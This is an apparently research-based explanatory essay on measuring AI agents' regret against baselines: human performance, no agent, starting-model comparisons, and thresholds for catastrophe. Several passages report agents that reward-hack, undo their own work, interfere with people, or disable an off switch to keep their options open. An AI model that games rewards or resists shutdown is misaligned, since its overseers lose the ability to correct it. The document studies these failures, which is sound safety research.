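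They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the preferences contain no errors and cover every pair of possible runs. They ran experiments in all the environments above except the chatbot, and generated preferences from the true reward, with some random error, instead of asking people. Three of the reference policies imitated real governments' pandemic measures, a few expert demonstrations of insulin dosing and a few examples of human driving. The fourth, in the tomato environment, watered only some of the plants. The trained policies beat the reference policies in all four environments.

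Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a randomly initialized reference policy, and their method still matched or outperformed the alternatives. A guarantee of doing at least as well as such a policy is very weak. But a bad policy can be useful in training, because comparing its runs with the agent's can reveal what the proxy gets wrong.

### An agent that does no worse than its user

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turns comparison with a human into a requirement. Under Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, an AI shouldn't make things worse, in the user's own estimation, than if the user had carried on alone. The formal version averages over the worlds the AI might be in:

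average of max(0, V(user alone) − V(AI)) ≤ ε

where V is the value of the outcome to the user and ε is a small tolerance. The maximum prevents gains in one world from making up for losses in another. Suppose an AI would leave the user 30 points better off in one world and 10 points worse off in another, and both are equally likely. Its average regret against the user is −10, which looks excellent, but its average shortfall is 5, so it fails if the tolerance is below 5.

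An AI can meet this requirement by leaving every step to the user, which is safe but useless. Kosoy suggests that the AI could do better by predicting several things the user might do next and choosing the one after which the user would report the best prospects. The AI might then pick something that makes the user feel optimistic without improving their prospects, such as taking a drug. But if the user had a 1 percent chance of taking the drug anyway, and the AI picks from the most promising fifth of what the user might do, that chance rises to at most 5 percent.

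This caution limits what the AI can achieve. A chess program that only makes moves its user might have made can beat the user but would probably lose to an unrestricted program. Kosoy accepts this limit in exchange for safety. The approach also depends on reliable information about what the user wants and would do.

An AI could also match the user's performance now while limiting what can be achieved later. Suppose the grocer's agent signs a ten-year exclusive contract with a wholesaler. For the first year, the shop earns exactly what the grocer would have earned alone. Then a better agent becomes available, which could earn 9 points a week without the contract but only 5 with it. A comparison covering only the first year would leave out this loss of 4 points a week.

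Kosoy therefore also proposes comparing two mixed policies. The first follows the user's usual policy until some event, such as the arrival of the better agent, and then switches to the policy the user believes is best. The second follows the AI's policy until the same event and then makes the same switch. The AI's dangerousness is the value of the first minus the value of the second, which here is 4 points for each week left on the contract. An AI that did irreversible damage to stop people from switching it off would also be highly dangerous by this measure.

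### Learning from an advisor

A human can also help an agent learn without serving as the standard. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the optimum but lets the agent hand any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. This helps the agent avoid traps such as the lifetime contract with the wrong supplier.

The advisor has to be "sane", which here means never taking an action that destroys long-term value and having at least some small chance of taking the best one. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and proceeds as follows:

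1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable each one is, and plans as if it were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If not, it lets the advisor act.
3. It updates the probabilities using what it observes and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.
4. After a set number of steps, it picks a hypothesis again.

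In the supplier example, the agent would leave the contract to a grocer who knows both suppliers, then do the weekly ordering itself. Kosoy proves that regret per step approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead, even in environments with traps. Making the planning horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on regret per step and only about doubles the number of steps the agent hands over.

A sane advisor can be a very weak baseline. If no action does lasting harm, a person who acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that outperforms this person may have learned little. The proof fails if the advisor can enter traps, as human experts sometimes do.

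*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* similarly uses the existing policy as a fallback. The method changes that policy only where its model of the environment is accurate. Finding the best such policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general, and the paper uses an approximation.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting point

Developers who fine-tune a language model have an obvious baseline in the model they started with. Many already keep the new model close to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from a reward based on people's preferences, developers usually penalize the new model for giving answers the original model would have been unlikely to give.

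Regret against the optimum can again be split as in *Best-of-Tails*, this time around the starting model:

Regret = [J(optimum) − J(starting model)] − [J(new model) − J(starting model)]

Suppose the best possible answers are worth 100 and the starting model's are worth 40, a shortfall of 60. One fine-tuned version's answers are worth 55, so its regret is 60 − 15 = 45. Another version, trained on a bad proxy, gives answers worth 30, so its regret is 60 + 10 = 70. Both regrets mostly reflect the starting model's shortfall, although fine-tuning improved the answers in the first case and made them worse in the second.

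In the chatbot row of the table above, training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward by 7.21, while the best penalized version raised it by only 0.57. With the standard kind of penalty used for chatbots, the gain was 0.44. The "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not from people, so these figures measure how well one model stands in for another.

*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen, shows how such a gain can disappear without any further training. They had small language models write between 1 and 1,024 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy improved at first as the number of answers grew. With still more answers, methods that strongly favored the top-scoring ones became less accurate, even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

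A developer can't always reach the optimum by choosing better among the starting model's answers. If the model produces the best answer once in a thousand tries, a hundred tries will include it less than 10 percent of the time, so the developer needs a better starting model or many more tries.

A comparison with the starting model also does not measure that model's own faults. If the starting model flatters users constantly, a version that flatters them slightly less counts as an improvement. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide gradual decline. If a developer accepts any new model that is at most 1 point worse than the last, the model could be 10 points worse than the original after ten releases. Keeping the original as a second reference would reveal this.

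### Which human?

"Better than a human" can mean many things. Suppose the grocer's agent, which earns 60, faces these alternatives:

| Who does the ordering | Value | Regret of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A shop assistant who has never ordered stock | 45 | −15 |
| The experienced buyer | 70 | 10 |
| The buyer with forecasting software | 80 | 20 |
| The buyer with the agent's suggestions | 85 | 25 |

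A decision about delegation should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job, using their usual tools. If the buyer already uses forecasting software, taking it away for the test would make the agent look 10 points better. If the shop can't afford a buyer, comparing the agent with one would make it look worse than comparing it with the assistant, who is the grocer's real alternative. The average of all people who could do a task is seldom the right reference, because the average person doesn't usually do it.

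The last row of the table shows why testing the agent only on its own can mislead. The agent does worse than the buyer, but the buyer earns 15 points more with the agent's suggestions than alone. A grocer who tested the agent only as a replacement for the buyer would reject it and miss those 15 points. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue for testing people and AI working together, which they call centaur evaluations. They hope such tests will shift AI development from automation toward collaboration.

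Once researchers have chosen a group of people, they have to measure the group's performance properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and give another point of reference, such as expert judgment.

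The number of people matters because human performance varies so much. Suppose five experienced buyers each run the shop and earn 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Their average is 70, with a standard error (how far such an average is likely to be from the true one) of about 11, so an agent that earns 60 could easily be as good as the average buyer. The agent's regret is 40 if the researchers report only the best buyer and −20 if they report only the worst. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification if the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of summary as the AI's. An AI's best result in ten tries shouldn't be compared with a person's average.

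Developers don't report their tests consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three AI developers' spring 2025 reports with the STREAM standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. The comparison covers the standard as a whole, so it doesn't show how good the human baselines were.

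Delegation can also change the human baseline. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice in organizations, suggests that firms may hand contested decisions to AI partly to avoid internal arguments, and may then lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves. The shop's buyer could similarly get out of practice. If the buyer could now earn only 50, the agent's regret would fall from 10 to −10 even though the agent hadn't improved. The grocer should use the buyer's current value to decide who orders next week, but the buyer's original value of 70 to judge whether delegating was a good idea.

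### Weak baselines and sharp thresholds

A low enough baseline makes almost any agent look good. In the tomato environment, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worth 2.35, which counts as reward hacking because the base policy is worth 5.86. If Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen a base policy worth 2, the same policy would not have counted as reward hacking. The choice of base policy can also change whether a reward qualifies as a proxy, because the correlation depends on which situations the base policy reaches. A developer who chooses the base policy after seeing the results can therefore affect the verdict in both ways.

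Any definition based only on whether an agent falls below a baseline also doesn't account for how far below it falls. In the pandemic environment, one of the penalized policies earned −12.29, while the base policy earned −12.26. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.05. Taken literally, the definition classifies this policy as reward hacking, along with the unpenalized policy that earned −29.57.

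Regret distinguishes the two (0.03 versus 17.31), so researchers should report it alongside the verdict. Even so, if the base policy imitates a government that handled the pandemic terribly, a policy that does better may still lead to avoidable deaths.

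## What does comparison with having no agent show?

The grocer's agent has a regret of −20 against having no agent, since it earns 60 and the wholesaler's standing order would earn 40.

A researcher who makes this comparison has to decide what would happen without the agent. "Doing nothing" can mean several things, which can lead to very different scores.

### Three ways of doing nothing

Suppose a woman driving on a highway hands control to an AI agent while the car is moving. The agent gets her to her destination a little later than she would have arrived by herself. These are invented values for her trip:

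| What "nothing" means | What happens | Value | Regret of an agent worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploying the agent | She keeps driving and arrives on time | 80 | 10 |
| Deploying the agent but having it take no action | The car leaves the road at the next bend | −1,000 | −1,070 |
| Freezing the world at the handover | She is unhurt but never arrives | 0 | −70 |

The agent is slightly worse than no agent, but it appears to save lives when compared with an agent that takes no action, as would any driver who avoids a crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a car that is already moving at the handover to show that inaction isn't always safe. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) extends the point to any task that needs a continuous series of actions and in which stopping suddenly does harm. Freezing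 the world isn't a real alternative, since no policy could stop the traffic and the weather.

An agent that does nothing can also differ from an absent one because people react to its presence. A grocer who knows that an agent is running may stop checking the shelves, even if the agent never orders anything. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore measure an AI's effects against a world in which nobody succeeded in turning it on. They imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people can't see whether it is running, and any visible difference comes from its decisions. If the signal failed, people would probably try again, so a researcher also has to specify that they don't.

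### Baselines for side effects

Much of the work on these alternatives comes from research on side effects. If designers reward a robot for carrying a box across a room and forget to mention the vase in its path, the robot may break the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such damage by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

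reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. The designer chooses the baseline state and the measure of distance separately. The paper's main measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability across all possible states of the environment, where the loss for each state is how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline state. Breaking one vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts many more states out of reach.

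Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- **Starting state.** The world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction.** The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it actually did except its latest action.

Using the starting state as the baseline can lead an agent to interfere with other people. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which doesn't delay it in reaching the goal.

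The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi without the agent. But it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. To remove this deviation, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

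With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for each action only once. After the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with each combination of baseline and distance measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired one. These are the results for relative reachability in its standard form, which also counts a state as harder to reach if getting there takes longer:

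| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Adding a penalty with the wrong baseline lowered these scores to 0, so the penalty caused the bad behavior it was meant to prevent.

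The distance measure matters too. If it counts only lasting losses, the agent incurs no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt, since it could put the vase back. With no penalty to avoid, the agent leaves the vase off the belt, even with the inaction baseline. A cruder measure, which considers only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, failed with every baseline in a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Both available pushes were irreversible, so the agent received the same penalty for pushing the box aside as for getting it permanently stuck in a corner.

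Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it shatters, doing nothing would not save it. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once with its latest action and once without it. They don't have a similar fix for an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such baselines are hard to define in a way that works for every task.

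### When an agent should undo its work

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by much the same team, recommended running the baseline from the start after all. In one example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. If the comparison is with a world where the agent never opened the door, it does have a reason to close it.

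Lindner and colleagues explain why both recommendations are reasonable. People want an agent to undo a change that was only a means to an end, such as opening the door, but not a change that was the purpose of the task, such as saving the vase. Using inaction from the start as the baseline encourages the agent to undo both kinds of change, while using stepwise inaction doesn't encourage it to undo either.

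One solution is to run the baseline from the start and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the finished task may also make the agent ignore side effects. Some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist being switched off.

Undoing an old change can also do harm, because people adapt to it. If the grocer's agent rearranged the storeroom a year ago and the staff have learned the new layout, restoring the old one would slow them down. Naiff and Goel suggest that offsetting is more acceptable over short periods, so a designer might compare the agent's plan with inaction over a limited window. The agent would then still close a door it had just opened, but it would not undo last year's rearrangement of the storeroom.

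Small actions can have huge consequences by chance, which complicates any comparison with inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for a different candidate and decides the result. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung the vote. They propose counting only differences that someone could have predicted. But an agent that predicts very well can foresee more of these differences. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty for impact may then stop it from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real damage.

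### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation, the method at the center of Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also compares each action with doing nothing. It measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ(action) is the most the agent could earn toward goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sums run over all the other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

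Suppose the other goals are to run a flower stall and to hold a cheese tasting. If the agent waits, it could earn 8 from the flowers or 12 from the tasting. If it sells the refrigerator, it could earn 7 from the flowers but only 3 from the tasting. The changes are 1 and 9, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 10/20, or about 0.34. The agent sells the refrigerator only if the sale increases its reward enough to offset the penalty.

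Turner aims to keep regret low while designers are still correcting the reward. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. Turner usually used 30 randomly generated goals, and in one test as few as five prevented the side effect, although the designers' true goal wasn't among them.

The full method passed all five of Turner's grid tests if the agent could plan ahead with an accurate model of its environment. Changing the baseline brought back familiar problems. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person, and with inaction from the start, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. Another version kept the full method's baseline but penalized only losses of ability, and its agent disabled its off switch, since staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any goal.

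Turner also explains what designers assume when they choose each baseline. If they choose the starting state, they assume that the world is already arranged as it should be. If they choose inaction, they assume that processes under way at the start will arrange it well. If they choose stepwise inaction, they assume that people will keep adjusting the world in response to the agent.

### Low impact can mean low value

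Marklund and colleagues point out that side-effects researchers use these baselines to constrain what an agent does, not to score how well it serves anyone. An impact penalty can count improvements as deviations, just as it counts damage. The default outcome can also be terrible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* accepts this, on the grounds that the agent doesn't cause bad outcomes that would have happened anyway.

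Impact and value can diverge widely, as an experiment based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child shows. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) first rewarded an agent only for reaching a goal quickly. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside blocked the way. The agent smashed the vat, which freed the person, in 98.7 percent of its last 100 training episodes. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty for side effects, the agent walked around the vat and rescued the person in only 0.3 percent of those episodes. When they also added a reward for empathy, the rescue rate rose to 99.8 percent.

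If we measure value instead, the agent that smashes the vat is far better than no agent, because a life matters much more than a vat. The agent that walks around the vat leaves the trapped person no better off than if there were no agent. To calculate regret, a researcher therefore has to work out how good the world would be without the agent, rather than how different it would be.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

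An agent that falls below the no-agent value is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, like the robot that knocks over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference, the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences.

Even without the agent, the state of the world is closely related to what people want. People have built houses and roads to suit themselves and continue to improve them. They also evolved on Earth, so they want oxygen and find it in the air. The orthogonal value ignores this relationship. It is defined as the average value of a sequence of states drawn, independently of what people want, from the simplest possible probability distribution, which is the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

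Let V₀ be the no-agent value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. For any η (eta) between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥)

An agent is η-catastrophic exactly when its normalized regret is at least η, with the no-agent value as the reference and the orthogonal value as the floor. For example, a half-catastrophic agent destroys at least half of the difference in value between the world people would otherwise have and a world unrelated to their wishes.

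Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. The current square represents the state of the world. The designer wants the world to be near a good square and far from a bad one, both placed at random. The reward is close to 1 near the good square and close to −1 near the bad one. Past human activity has already brought the world fairly close to the good square. Without the agent, people move the world one square closer with 80 percent probability at each step until it reaches the good square. The discount factor is 0.9.

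If the world stayed where it is, it would be worth about 4.1. Further human progress adds about 3.7, so the no-agent value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0 because a square picked without regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad square as near the good one. The threshold for half-catastrophic performance is therefore 7.8 − 0.5 × 7.8, or 3.9.

In this grid too, having an agent that does nothing is different from having no agent. An agent that always stays put is worth 4.1, so its normalized regret is 3.7/7.8, or about 0.47. That is nearly halfway to catastrophic, even though the agent destroys nothing that people have built, because it prevents everything they would have gone on to do.

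### Random blocks and ruined cities

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that few people would call any route through a grid a catastrophe. To show that the drop to orthogonal value should be called one, they use an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A designer has spent a long time working on a beautiful city. The designer has a phobia of spiders and would rather have no city than one in which every building looks like a giant spider.

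Suppose the game world has a billion cells, each filled with one of 440 kinds of block. A Python program that makes every arrangement equally likely needs only 12 symbols, not counting the opening and closing code that all such programs share. The resulting arrangement is almost certainly a jumble with no houses or parks. Another short program fills the whole world with air.

The simplest distribution might be neither of these, but its program can't be longer than 12 symbols. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that 12 symbols are too few to describe a house or a park, so the city would be lost whichever distribution is simplest. Twelve symbols are also too few to describe a giant spider, so the result would still be far better than the worst possible one.

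The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the designer's ideal city. The simplest distribution might then produce that city every time, and the orthogonal value would be the best value possible. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results. They prove that a simple distribution can't put much probability on any one complex state, but which states count as complex also depends on the language. It is an open question whether there is a deeper reason why simple states are rarely desirable.

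Outside toy examples, the orthogonal value is also hard to calculate. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, and nobody can list every possible state of the real world. The grocer therefore can't use the definition to score an ordering agent, but theorists can still use it to ask when misaligned agents would be catastrophic, which is what Marklund and colleagues designed it for.

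### Other measures of disaster

Marklund and colleagues considered several other values for the low end of the scale. They rejected the worst possible value because only a capable and malicious agent would produce it. Most alignment researchers worry more about agents that do damage while pursuing some other goal, as people do when they cut down a rainforest. The animals living there suffer terribly, but less than they would if people set out to torture them.

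A reference policy of random actions represents different amounts of harm in different settings. An agent that presses random keys in Minecraft would hardly affect the city, so its value would be only slightly below the no-agent value. An agent that presses random buttons in the control room of a chemical plant could cause a disaster.

In an earlier version of the definition, Marklund and colleagues used as their benchmark for catastrophic performance the value that a maximally competent agent would produce while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped this benchmark because it works only if such an agent would cause a catastrophe, which isn't obvious in every environment. If the agent were harmless, the definition would label harmless performance catastrophic.

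### When the world gets worse anyway

The no-agent value can fall while the agent stays the same, just as the value of a buyer who gets out of practice can. Suppose a supermarket opens across the street, reducing the standing order's value to the grocer from 40 to 5. The regret of an agent worth 10 then falls from 30 to −5.

A falling no-agent value also distorts the scale of catastrophe. If the orthogonal value is 0, then before the supermarket opens, an agent that breaks 3 points' worth of eggs destroys 3/40, or 7.5 percent, of what the grocer has to lose. After it opens, the same breakage destroys 3/5, or 60 percent, which makes the agent more than half-catastrophic. A researcher who reports only η would hide that the loss is 3 points in both cases.

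The rule gives contradictory results if the no-agent value is below the orthogonal value. Suppose another Minecraft player is filling the world with giant spiders, so that the no-agent value is −5 while a random jumble is worth 0. An agent that removes most of the spiders raises the value to −1. With η = 1, the threshold is 0, so this agent counts as fully catastrophic. With η = 0.5, the threshold is −2.5, so it doesn't count as even half-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues state that their definition is meaningful only if the no-agent value is the higher of the two, and they regard the exceptions as contrived. They are probably right about most real situations, but a researcher should check that the condition holds before applying the rule to someone whose prospects are very bad.

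Comparison with no agent also doesn't count benefits that the agent could have provided but didn't, as with the mouse that runs past the cheese. A medical agent that discovers a cheap vaccine and keeps it secret has no regret by this measure either. A definition of catastrophe can reasonably leave out such missed benefits.

Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty, so their measure can also hide a risk of disaster. Suppose the no-agent value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent has a 99 percent chance of raising the value to 110 and a 1 percent chance of reducing it to 0, which would destroy everything people had. The agent still counts as beneficial because its average value, 108.9, is above 100.

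### Harm and benefit

One way to keep such losses visible is to add up harms and benefits separately. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken a default action instead:

harm = average of max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken))

U is the value of the outcome to that person. As in Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, gains in one case can't make up for losses in another. Benefit has the same definition with the two values swapped, so regret against the default action is harm minus benefit. For the agent with the 1 percent risk, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 9.9, which gives a regret of −8.9.

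Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

| Per 100 patients | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

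Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, but 10 of them would have died anyway, so its harm is 0.1 per patient. Both treatments have a regret of −0.3 compared with no treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

Survival rates alone can't reveal this difference. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so a researcher needs a causal model of how the treatment works. An agent with such a model can apply an extra penalty for harm. Richens and colleagues applied this method to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat lower than the one with the largest average effect reduced harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

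Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that dislikes variation never makes the $10 trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that avoids harm compares its options with leaving the investment alone, so it never lowers Alice's expected return.

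### Who decides what the default is?

The default action determines what counts as harm. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because nobody expected her to. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does harm him. In both cases Bob wants the clubs and doesn't get them, but the default is different.

In the disease example, harm also depends on the default. A passerby who doesn't treat a dying patient causes no harm if the default is not to treat. A doctor who is required to give Treatment 1 but doesn't causes a harm of 0.3, because the treatment would have saved 30 patients in 100. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They treat the choice as part of the question, as researchers do when they choose what to compare a drug with. They also caution that the passerby's failure to help may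 be wrong even if it causes no harm.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival account that uses a default level of well-being in place of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level. In one example, a hospital system reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses a tumor that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy matter. Beckers and colleagues treat such disputes as disagreements about the default, and they think a strength of their definition is that it makes these disagreements explicit.

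In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but Bob, who owns the self-driving car, would need 10 seconds to take over. His car steers into a safety fence, and he is injured. Both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries if his car had taken no action, so it did no harm compared with that default. Bob insists that he could have driven around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If the default is instead that Bob never used the self-driving system, whether the car harmed him depends on whether he would have noticed the obstacle sooner.

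Richens and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default level can make a wrongful act count as harmless. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob and Eve pays him back. If the default is what Bob had before the theft, Alice's theft is harmless, because he ends up no worse off than he started. Richens and colleagues also object to comparing each outcome with the best available alternative. By that standard, even Treatment 1 is harmful, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on Treatment 2.

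Comparison with no agent has a similar problem if something else would have done the same damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Without Alice, Bob would still have lost his clubs, so he seems no worse off because of her. A developer could likewise defend a harmful AI agent by arguing that a competitor was about to release one just like it. Richens and colleagues handle the theft by supposing that Alice had left the clubs alone and that Eve, as actually happened, had not stolen them either. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice did harm him. For the developer, that means comparing the agent with a world in which neither company releases one. Comparison with the ordinary no-agent value, where the competitor goes ahead, still shows whether stopping this one agent would have made people better off.

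## Why divide regret by a range, and which range?

Regret is measured in the units of the reward, whatever the reference policy. For example, counting the grocer's points in tenths turned a regret of 40 into 400 without changing the grocer's preferences. Turner objects to unscaled regret for this reason in an appendix on regret.

Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, show that units can make regret misleading. They tested learning algorithms on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and then multiplied all the payoffs by 50. Three of the algorithms made the same decisions, so their regret was exactly 50 times as large. For one version of the paper's own method, median regret rose from 9 to 450.

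Another algorithm, R-UCB, behaved differently when the payoffs were multiplied by 50, because the bonus it gives to rarely tried options doesn't depend on the payoffs. In one problem, its median and mean regret were both 31.8 before the multiplication. Afterward they were 75 and 833, or 1.5 and 16.7 in the original units, so R-UCB did better even though its raw regret rose. Dividing regret by a range that also grows 50-fold removes the effect of the change in units, so any remaining difference comes from the change in behavior.

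### From the best policy to the worst

Dividing regret by the value of the best policy removes the units, but the score then changes when a constant is added to every week's reward. The grocer's agent scores 40/100, or 0.4. If the grocer awards one extra point every week regardless of what happens, the optimum rises to 110 and the score falls to 0.36. If the grocer instead deducts 10 points every week, the optimum is 0 and the score is undefined.

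Turner avoids this problem by dividing by the distance from the best policy to the worst, and calls the result proportional regret:

Proportional regret = (J(best) − J(agent)) / (J(best) − J(worst))

This is normalized regret with the optimum as the reference and the worst policy as the floor, so changing the units or adding a point each week doesn't affect it. If the worst policy is worth −100, the grocer's agent again scores 0.2.

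Proportional regret is also symmetrical. Suppose a rival wants the opposite of everything the grocer wants, so that a policy worth J to the grocer is worth −J to the rival. The grocer's worst policy is the rival's best, and the other way around. If the agent's proportional regret is x for the grocer, then for the rival it is

(−J(worst) + J(agent)) / (−J(worst) + J(best)) = 1 − x

The agent that scores 0.2 for the grocer therefore scores 0.8 for the rival. Using random play as the floor breaks this symmetry. If random ordering is worth 10 to the grocer, the agent scores 0.44 for the grocer but 160/110, or 1.45, for the rival.

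Turner uses the symmetry to prove a limit on what an uninformed agent can guarantee. If an agent can't find out whether it should serve the grocer or the rival, its two scores add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. The earlier mirror-image proof about corrupted rewards works in much the same way.

The agent can do better if its designers can correct it later. Suppose they switch it to the best policy for the true reward after t steps, and from there it can return with certainty to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, which is about 0.14 when γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice before the correction, its worst-case proportional regret can be as high as 1.

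The limit of 0.14 applies to every reward function. Raw regret could have no such limit, because multiplying the reward by a thousand also multiplies the regret by a thousand.

### How much was there to lose?

A developer who trains an agent on a proxy would like to know in advance how much true value this could cost. Skalse and colleagues look for a measure of distance between two rewards that can provide such a guarantee. They call a measure sound if, whenever the proxy R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁,

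J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

The left side is regret under the true reward R₁, as defined earlier. U is the same constant for all rewards, and the expression in parentheses is the range Turner uses.

One argument for dividing regret by a range is that a loss is large if it is most of what could have been lost, however big the raw rewards are. Suppose the grocer's reward includes rent from a tenant upstairs, which is worth 10,000 points whatever the agent orders. The best ordering policy adds 5 points and the worst adds nothing. An agent that adds 1 point loses 4 of the 5 points that depended on it, so its proportional regret is 0.8. The same loss looks trivial when compared with the 10,000 points of rent.

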